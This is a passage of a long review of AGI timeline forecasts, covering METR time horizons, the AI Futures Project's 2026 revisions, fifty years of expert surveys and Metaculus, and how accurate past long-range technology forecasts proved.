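In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, praised the care that went into METR's problems but objected to using human time to measure difficulty at all. Different tasks are hard for people and for models. Counting the letters in a word takes a person seconds, but models that could write whole programs long failed at it. Kwa and colleagues partly answer this objection with their finding that human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' average success on their tasks. That makes it a good measure of difficulty for this kind of work, but doesn't show that it is equally good for other kinds.

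Even within software, the horizon depends on the task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's set, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work. The same model may therefore have a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on one kind of programming than on another. If the horizon doubles every four months, it takes about two years to grow by that much.

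The measured length of a task also depends on which people METR times. Kwa and colleagues tested models on problems from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on these problems as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A "one-month task" for someone new to a project could be two days' work for an employee who knows it.

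Models also succeeded less often on messy tasks, where feedback is unclear or the model has to seek out information. But performance on the messier tasks improved at a similar pace, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau. These comparisons favour their view that the growth rate is more reliable than the level, at least for software. They also explain why the Second Thoughts essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* rejected the popular reading of the study as a forecast of AGI within five years.

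### From horizons to the AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project first derived the effective compute needed for an automated coder from a time horizon. Its members doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also considered the method weak because people disagree strongly about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less effective compute than the one before, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

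In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways of setting the requirement. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central inputs were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

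The required uplift has little effect on this result. Raising it from 20 to 32, the figure in the project's full model, adds less than four months. Today's uplift matters far more. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With his other inputs unchanged, the automated coder arrives in 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04 and in September 2027 if it is 4. The growth rate is also uncertain. It is based on surveys in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a median for selected heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean.

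The other new method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extend this relationship until revenue reaches a level they think would correspond to an automated coder.

All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo saw this as a reason for more confidence. It is only a modest reason, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, but admit that they may have favoured their existing views without realising it.

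The forecasts have changed considerably within the year. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, as Kokotajlo and colleagues reported. The August medians were slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought his own model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. All the August forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible.

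### The November revision

A larger change came from METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4% in even the project's most aggressive forecast.

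Kokotajlo had previously given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. After METR's report, all the forecasters thought it likely to arrive during 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| What the method extends | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
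| Employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| The research speedup that comes with each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

These dates are not independent, since most rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's data or both. The last date needs particular caution because it is based on only a small share of the simulated futures from a model that the evidence had just contradicted. When Lifland and colleagues also required those simulations to show a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which they thought realistic, the date moved later. They looked for the model's mistake but could not firmly identify it.

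METR's own figure could also be too high. Its main evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The first warning is serious because Redwood found that models are furthest ahead on such tasks. But progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research.

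In a response published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi thought the revision was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He noted that small changes in acceleration can move the date by a lot.

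### The level is still a guess

Forecasts from measured ability have the same structure as Moravec's. They use METR's time horizon in place of computing power and the horizon's growth in place of Moore's law. The forecaster still has to decide what horizon would amount to AGI, because METR can measure only the current horizon and how fast it grows, within the limits of its tasks.

If the doubling time is fixed, the error rule gives how far a wrong guess about the required horizon shifts the forecast date. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which brings the date forward by about six months if horizons double every four months, and by about eleven if they double every 207 days. The next table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, which was 70 minutes in February 2026, and counts a month as 167 working hours.

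| Required 80% horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | late 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| One year | autumn 2028 | autumn 2029 | early 2032 |
| Three years | early 2029 | early 2030 | early 2033 |
| Forty years, a whole career | early 2030 | mid-2031 | early 2035 |

If some horizon is enough, the table shows that the choice of horizon changes the date fairly little. Raising the requirement from a month to a career, a factor of 480, delays the date by about three years if the horizon doubles every four months. Cotra's anchors differed by far more.

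Kokotajlo's own median was mid-2028, over a year earlier than the table's date for a one-year horizon and a four-month doubling. The date is presumably earlier because his model has each doubling take less time than the last. The forecast date can therefore depend more on how long the doublings take than on the horizon required, and past doublings don't establish how long future ones will take.

The table is much less reassuring to anyone who doubts that a horizon measured on software tasks could ever amount to AGI. A model might complete year-long programming projects and still fail at work where success is hard to check or has never been defined in writing. In that case, longer horizons on software tasks wouldn't supply the missing ability, and no row of the table would apply. Coding uplift avoids part of this problem because engineers' speed is closer to what an automated coder is supposed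 to replace. But an automated coder is only a step towards AGI, and forecasting the rest of the way requires further assumptions about research.

### What would a compute slowdown do?

Forecasters can extend capability trends without counting FLOP, but those trends may still depend on compute. The horizon has grown during years when training compute also grew about fourfold annually, and there is no record of how it behaves when compute is not growing. The AI Futures model makes the dependence explicit by assuming that each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, also depends on effective compute, and cites Moravec's 1976 essay and Cotra's report as the inspiration.

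The growth rates from Genewein and colleagues allow a rough test. Suppose that spending on computing stops growing, hardware keeps improving 1.5-fold a year, and the horizon's growth keeps pace with that of effective compute. The result then depends on what happens to algorithmic progress, which otherwise runs at threefold a year:

| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time for a thousandfold gain | Horizon doubles every |
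|---|---|---|---|
| Present trends continue | 11-fold | 2.9 years | 4 months |
| Spending stalls, methods improve as before | 4.5-fold | 4.6 years | 6.4 months |
| Spending stalls, methods slow in proportion to compute | 2.1-fold | 9.3 years | 13 months |
| Spending stalls, AI doubles the pace of better methods | 13.5-fold | 2.7 years | 3.7 months |

If spending stalled at the start of 2028, the one-year horizon would arrive in autumn 2030 in the second scenario and mid-2033 in the third, instead of autumn 2029. The delays are larger for more distant targets because more of the wait falls after the slowdown. The same effect appears in the AI Futures Project's model, where growth in compute and in the number of researchers slows over time. So if an automated coder hasn't arrived within a few years, the remaining probability spreads over many later years.

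A stall would do much less to slow the spread of abilities that AI already has. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better hardware and methods would still cut the computing cost of a given AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so AI could keep spreading through the economy while the best models improved slowly.

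The last two scenarios differ only in how better methods respond to a shortage of compute. METR's report gives some support to the optimistic one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. So progress can speed up without faster growth in compute. But Anthropic's training compute kept growing, and the researchers using AI still needed chips for their experiments. The MIT group's finding about scale also favours the slower scenario.

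## What do experts and forecasters expect, and how reliable are their answers?

Most of the forecasts so far came from one person or a small team with a model. Another way to get a date is to ask many people who know the field and combine their answers. Respondents don't have to agree on a compute requirement or a growth rate, because each can weigh hardware, methods and missing ideas as they like. But outsiders see only the answers, so they can't check the reasoning.

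### Fifty years of surveys

In 1972, Donald Michie, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, conducted an early survey, which he published in *Nature* the next year. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. Nearly all of them chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50, in roughly equal numbers, so the median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

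Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and probably 2012, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that collects evidence on AI forecasts. Kruel asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, provided no catastrophe stopped progress. Twenty people answered in full, and their median answers were 2025, 2035 and 2070. His question left out physical work, so an AI could meet its standard more easily than those of most later questions. AI Impacts classed at least ten of his interviewees as AGI researchers, who presumably chose that work because they thought AGI was achievable.

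In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy of AI, people at AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. About 170 of the 549 people they contacted replied. The respondents' combined answer, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, was a 50% chance that a machine able to carry out most human professions would exist by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

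AI Impacts then began larger surveys, writing to everyone who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The 352 researchers who replied in 2016 gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2061, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts has since repeated the survey three times with almost identical questions. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The survey's 50% date was 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

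| Asked in | Respondents | What the AI must do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 (Michie) | 67 | match adult human intelligence | about 2022 |
| 2011–12 (Kruel) | 20 | match people at science, maths, engineering and programming | 2035 |
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | about 170 | do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 (AI Impacts) | 352 | do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
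| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 289 | do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker | 2060 |
| 2022 (AI Impacts) | 738 | as in 2016 | 2059 |
| 2023 (AI Impacts) | 2,778 | as in 2016 | 2047 |
| December 2024 (AI Impacts) | 1,580 | as in 2016 | 2042 |

Survey forecasts for general AI moved later before they moved earlier. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 earlier surveys and found that most had combined dates between 2035 and 2050, while most of those since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. Part of the shift to later dates probably reflects who answered and how demanding the definition was, since AI Impacts surveyed ordinary machine-learning researchers and asked when AI could do every task.

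By 2022 the expected date had hardly changed. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, reported that the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed since the earlier survey. The large change came in the next survey, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### Who answers

The people who reply may differ from those who don't. For the fourth survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of worrying bias when they compared respondents with non-respondents in 2019, although those who replied were more likely to be academics and had somewhat weaker publication records.

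Experts' answers could be biased in either direction. Sarma and colleagues point out that people who work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve. But Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

Those missing researchers may well expect AGI sooner. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. They agreed that AI might come to improve itself but disagreed about when, and the academics were more sceptical that this would lead to explosive growth. The interviews show that the two groups disagree, but there are too few to estimate how many years a fuller sample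 would move the median. They also don't show which group is right. Company researchers see unreleased systems, but they also have money and careers at stake.

### Panels, crowds and a quick poll

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys one panel of experts and compares their answers with those of the public and of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. In spring 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists. The median superforecaster put it at 2047.

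These dates come from a question in which panelists predict what other panelists will say. This makes it possible to settle questions that have no agreed test, but the answers are easy to misread. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute had to correct an earlier report after readers complained. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress, but the report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. The two are different because a forecaster could be certain that progress will be slow and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree.

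Experts also disagree a lot, which the averages don't show. In 2025 the institute asked experts how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to contribute, expect general AI sooner. In late July 2026, the median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900. The weaker system has to pass some exams, hold a humanlike conversation and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass as human under long questioning by judges, solve hard programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. Neither has to do every job, let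 alone more cheaply than people, so a forecaster could accept both the Metaculus date of 2032 and the survey date of 2042.

The median Metaculus date for the stronger system moved slightly later between December 2024 and July 2026, despite rapid progress. Benjamin Todd's 2025 review of expert forecasts recorded the December 2024 median as 2031.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers online. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 22.3% said AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore roughly 2029 to 2031. The poll defined AGI loosely, as AI that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and a small online poll can't represent the field.

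Some of the survey's respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough but didn't expect a long wait. 52.4% said it needs one, and 66% thought AGI was already here or at most five years away, so at least 18% must have held both views.

### All tasks or all occupations?

In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked some researchers about HLMI and others about the full automation of labour. Logically, the date for all occupations should be no later than the date for all tasks, but it has come decades later every time:

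| Asked in | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts says it is unclear why the gap is so large. The occupations version may have produced later dates because respondents first had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine replacing a priest or a prime minister may well give a date a century later. "Every task" is more abstract and may bring to mind tasks that AI already does well. If so, respondents considered the hard cases more seriously when asked about occupations, but they may also have mixed up whether a machine could do a job with whether anyone would let it.

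Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. Other answers do look inconsistent. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions two years after HLMI, which by definition already does every task better and more cheaply than people. The blogger thezvi objected to this estimate in *AI Impacts Survey*. A respondent could argue that "vastly" sets a higher bar, but he is probably right that many had not thought through what the definition implies.

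### A year or a probability?

The answers also depend on whether researchers ask for a number of years or a probability. Under the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents say how many years it will take for the chance that the event has happened to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Under the fixed-years wording, they give the chance that it will happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Someone with a definite forecast would give answers that fit the same probability curve under both wordings.

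People give different timelines depending on whether a survey gives them fixed years and asks for probabilities, or gives them fixed probabilities and asks for years. Zhang and colleagues gave each person only one version and found that fixed probabilities produced timelines 57% shorter. At that rate, a group that would put the 50% date 40 years away under the fixed-years wording would put it only 17 years away under the fixed-probabilities wording. The 2016 survey also found shorter timelines with fixed probabilities.

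Rewording one question changed forecasts almost as much as eight years of AI research, which included the invention of the transformer and the arrival of ChatGPT. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 60% over that time, from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether respondents' backgrounds predicted their answers. People with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America. But when the analysis also included features of the questionnaire, the wording of the question was the only significant predictor.

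To turn the answers into one date, analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's three points and then combine hundreds of curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both steps require judgement. For the 2016 answers, averaging everyone's probability for each year gives a 50% date of 2061, while taking the median of the curves' parameters gives 2058. This difference is much smaller than the effect of question wording. The choice of method matters more for very early and very late dates, partly because the usual curve assumes that the AI will eventually arrive and so cannot represent the view that it might never do so.

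### Predictions people volunteered

Surveys include people who would never have published a forecast, so Stuart Armstrong of Oxford and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, an AI risk organisation, looked at published forecasts instead. For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), they searched a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. They recorded whether each predictor was an expert and estimated the year by which that person thought human-level AI was as likely as not to have arrived.

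Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever decade they were made in. Experts and non-experts predicted similar waits, and current predictions resembled those that had already failed. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, made one of the best-known failed predictions in 1965, when he wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

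Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for such optimism, the Maes–Garreau law. It holds that people tend to predict a welcome technology for just before their own death, the last moment when it could save them. The writer Kevin Kelly named the law after the journalist Joel Garreau and the computer scientist Pattie Maes. Maes had noticed colleagues forecasting digital immortality for about when they would turn 70.

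To test this, Armstrong and Sotala estimated when each predictor would die, assuming a lifespan of 80 years, and compared that date with the one they predicted for AI. If the law held, the predicted dates would cluster shortly before the expected deaths. Instead, they were spread over decades before and after them. The test covers only predictors whose ages are known, and it can't show any individual's motives. But it is evidence against dismissing early dates as wishful thinking by people who hope to live to see AI.

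The cluster at 15 to 25 years is harder to interpret. Predicting the same wait year after year can be reasonable, even though a forecaster in 1970 and another in 2010 can't both be right that AI is 20 years away. Suppose that general AI depends on a discovery with a 4% chance of happening each year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it hasn't happened after 17 years is 0.96^17, or about 50%, so the median wait is about 17 years, and it stays the same until the discovery is made. Someone who believed this could keep predicting 17 years without contradicting themselves. But if they were forecasting from hardware trends, their predicted wait should shrink by a year every year unless they learned something new.

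The collection also underrepresents people who think AI is 300 years away, or that nobody can know when it will arrive, because they rarely publish a date. As a result, volunteered predictions tend to be earlier and more alike than the views of the field as a whole.

Armstrong and Sotala also could not fully measure accuracy, because human-level AI had not arrived. Every prediction whose date had passed was too early, and nobody could yet score the rest. Their comparison shows that experts disagreed about the date and predicted waiting times similar to those laypeople predicted. This is decent evidence that experts had no special knowledge of the date, but it does not show whether human-level AI will arrive early or late.

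The comparison also depends on who counts as an expert. AI Impacts later took an enlarged version of the same collection, which included Kruel's interviews, and separated AGI researchers from everyone else in AI. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner. The gap was about five years among the most optimistic members of each group and decades among the least optimistic.

### How good are the short forecasts?

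Nobody can score a forecast for 2047 yet, but people have made many shorter-term predictions about AI. In the summer and autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists predicted progress on several AI tests. One question was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, by 2025. Superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.

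According to the institute's 2025 review of the tournament, both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests, covering competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and reading comprehension. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Better language models caused all four surprises, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent misses would be.

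Earlier forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, asked professional forecasters to predict the best AI score a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Their median forecast was 12.7%, but the actual score was 50.3%. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do so before the end of 2022.

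Some forecasts have instead expected progress too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals are still hiring them. When members of the AI Futures Project graded their own scenario, *AI 2027*, they found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had predicted. So forecasters have mostly expected AI to pass a given test later than it did, but at least one eminent expert expected success on tests to let it replace a profession far too early.

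That distinction limits what we can infer about AGI from the olympiad result. A forecaster who underestimated progress in mathematics may also be underestimating progress in everything else. But nothing like HLMI arrived with the gold medal, so he may have been wrong only about how much general ability olympiad problems require. The institute's review also found no link between people's accuracy on its short-range questions and their views about long-run risks from AI and other causes. Selecting the most accurate participants would therefore not have identified one view of the distant future.

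### Do the answers fit together?

Short forecasts offer another check that doesn't require waiting. In April 2026 the best AI models could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its three groups how long this horizon would be at the end of the year, and when it would reach eight hours. The growth implied by the first answer gives a date to compare with the second:

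| Group | Median for the end of 2026 | Eight hours, if that pace continued | Eight hours, median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | autumn 2027 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | autumn 2027 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | late 2027 | 2037 |

The experts' forecast rises from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. Eight hours is 1.2 doublings further, so at that rate it should take about nine more months, but the median expert allowed about three years. The public expected nearly the same growth in 2026, then allowed about ten years to reach eight hours.

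An expert might expect progress to slow sharply in 2027, and Toby Ord has given reasons to think it could. It is less likely that so many members of the public had a sudden ten-year slowdown in mind. They probably based their answer to the short-term question on the current figure, and their answer to the other on a general sense that large changes take a long time. Superforecasters' answers are nearly consistent, perhaps because they have more practice checking one forecast against another.

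If respondents can't extend a trend consistently over four years, their answers for the 2040s deserve less trust. Both the experts and the public gave later dates for the longer-range question than their short-range answers imply.

### Did opinion follow the evidence?

Researchers' forecast date for HLMI moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were about 15 months apart. The favourable reading is that researchers saw what ChatGPT and its successors could do and rightly changed their minds. A sceptic can reply that if one year of news moves a forecast by 12 years, the earlier forecast can't have been very informative.

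These readings are more compatible than they sound. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thinks there is a 30% chance that present methods are enough for general AI, in which case it arrives between 2025 and 2045. Otherwise it needs a new idea and arrives between 2045 and 2125. She considers every year within each range equally likely, so her median is 2068. She then sees evidence that is three times as likely if present methods are enough as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they are enough rises to 56%, and her median moves to 2043.

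She has reasoned perfectly, yet moderate evidence has still moved her median date by 25 years. The median was always a poor summary of her views because it fell in a long stretch of years that she considered roughly equally likely. So a large shift doesn't prove that she forecast badly, but anyone who planned around her 2068 date as if it were a finding misunderstood how little support it had.

Other evidence suggests that many respondents had no such structured view. The 2019 survey asked about machines that could do over 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is less demanding than every task, yet respondents gave almost the same date as in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions against direct comparison because of such changes in wording, but people with a definite forecast should have given an earlier date for the less demanding standard.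 Zhang and colleagues calculate that, between the same two surveys, the forecast date for an AI-written novel on the *New York Times* bestseller list moved 25 years closer, to 2034. Respondents evidently noticed progress in language models but did not connect it to HLMI.

Zhang and colleagues also matched 49 people's 2016 answers with their 2019 answers. The group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, despite news of progress in language models. The researchers acknowledge that the change could be due to chance with so few people.

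The shift since 2022 looks more like a response to evidence. AI Impacts kept its questions almost the same, so wording can't explain the change, although a different mix of respondents might explain part of it. Between 2022 and 2024, the date for all occupations also moved 66 years earlier, though it was still implausibly far from the date for all tasks. Answers that are consistently biased can still show a change in expectations. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that researchers now expect HLMI sooner than they did, but poor evidence that it will arrive around 2042.

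The HLMI date has moved earlier in each of the last three surveys. If forecasters use evidence well, progress will sometimes be faster than they expect and sometimes slower, so the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable. Three moves are too few to prove a consistent bias, especially as the first was only two years, but the tests of 2022 and the inconsistent answers of 2026 also suggest that many respondents still allow too little for continued progress.

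The next survey will give some evidence on this. The researchers who gave the 2042 date answered before the olympiad gold, and almost two years before METR estimated that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace. If the next respondents move the date much earlier again, readers would have some reason to correct for the habit. If the date holds steady or moves later, as it did on Metaculus, the jump after ChatGPT will look more like a single large revision.

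## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Many old forecasts about other technologies can now be checked because their dates have passed, which isn't yet true of most forecasts of general AI. Researchers who checked these older forecasts report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that difference comes from how they defined success.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

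In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts mark each forecast on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 a good one that had come true, and a 3 something that hadn't happened yet but might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average mark was 2 or lower.

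About 45% of the forecasts passed. The rule was slightly generous, since a forecast could pass with four 1s and four 3s even though half the judges thought it hadn't happened. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. The judges gave some of their best marks to the widespread use of computers in business and to satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

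Albright's explanation was that computers and communication were already improving steadily and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend a visible trend. Kay (1998), writing about the futurology of the 1960s in *The future is not what it used to be*, thought the extraordinary progress of electronics had misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else was changing.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to appear. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of a general-knowledge answer tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

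Kahn and Wiener must have thought each innovation on their main list was more than 83% likely. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which it describes as even bets, give or take a factor of five, and odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%. This counts against a milder reading he considered, in which they meant only that each innovation on the main list was fairly likely.

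### Right by the deadline, or right about the date?

The highest overall score comes from military forecasting. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 predictions, nearly all for 2020, from five sources of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the developed world as a fully tested system, as a product on sale or in at least experimental use. They could give partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyberwarfare and command systems averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

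Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found a much lower success rate in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within a margin of 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A ten-year forecast could therefore be up to three years early or late. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for eleven years or more did, even though the longer forecasts were allowed larger errors.

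Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and engineers had it ready in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a success because the weapon existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because they would accept only a date from about 2013 to 2027. A high score for predicting what will exist by a deadline is therefore weak evidence that anyone can name the right year.

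Fye and colleagues found that experts made the most predictions that eventually came true, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. They also found that events were as likely to arrive earlier than forecast as later, contrary to the usual impression that technology forecasts are too optimistic. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* says that forecasts are generally too optimistic, but that wireless telephones and computers did better than even some of their inventors expected.

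Kott and Perconti also describe a study of 30-year forecasts. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. In 2011, Parente and Anderson-Parente judged 13 of these predictions correct. That is modestly better than chance, since coin tosses would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Horizon | Result |
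|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations | average mark of 2 or better from eight judges | 33 years | about 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | technological events with a predicted year | event within 30% of the horizon | up to 10 years | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | the same | the same | 11 years or more | 14% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies | technology exists by the deadline, with partial credit | 20–30 years | average score of 0.76 |
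| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care | happened, or didn't, as predicted | 30 years | 13 of 18 |

### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser re-examined most of these studies in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) and concluded that it is difficult to learn much from them. One reason is vague wording. A 1964 forecast predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a machine that can only do well on IQ tests, or one that plays chess better than people. Precise forecasts can also be hard to judge. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so whether the forecast was right depends on how close it had to be.

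Most old forecasts also lack probabilities. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time did very well if she gave each a 50% chance, but badly if she gave each 90%. Kott and Perconti had to remove any hedging from the forecasts they scored. When a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they treated this as an unqualified prediction that it would be.

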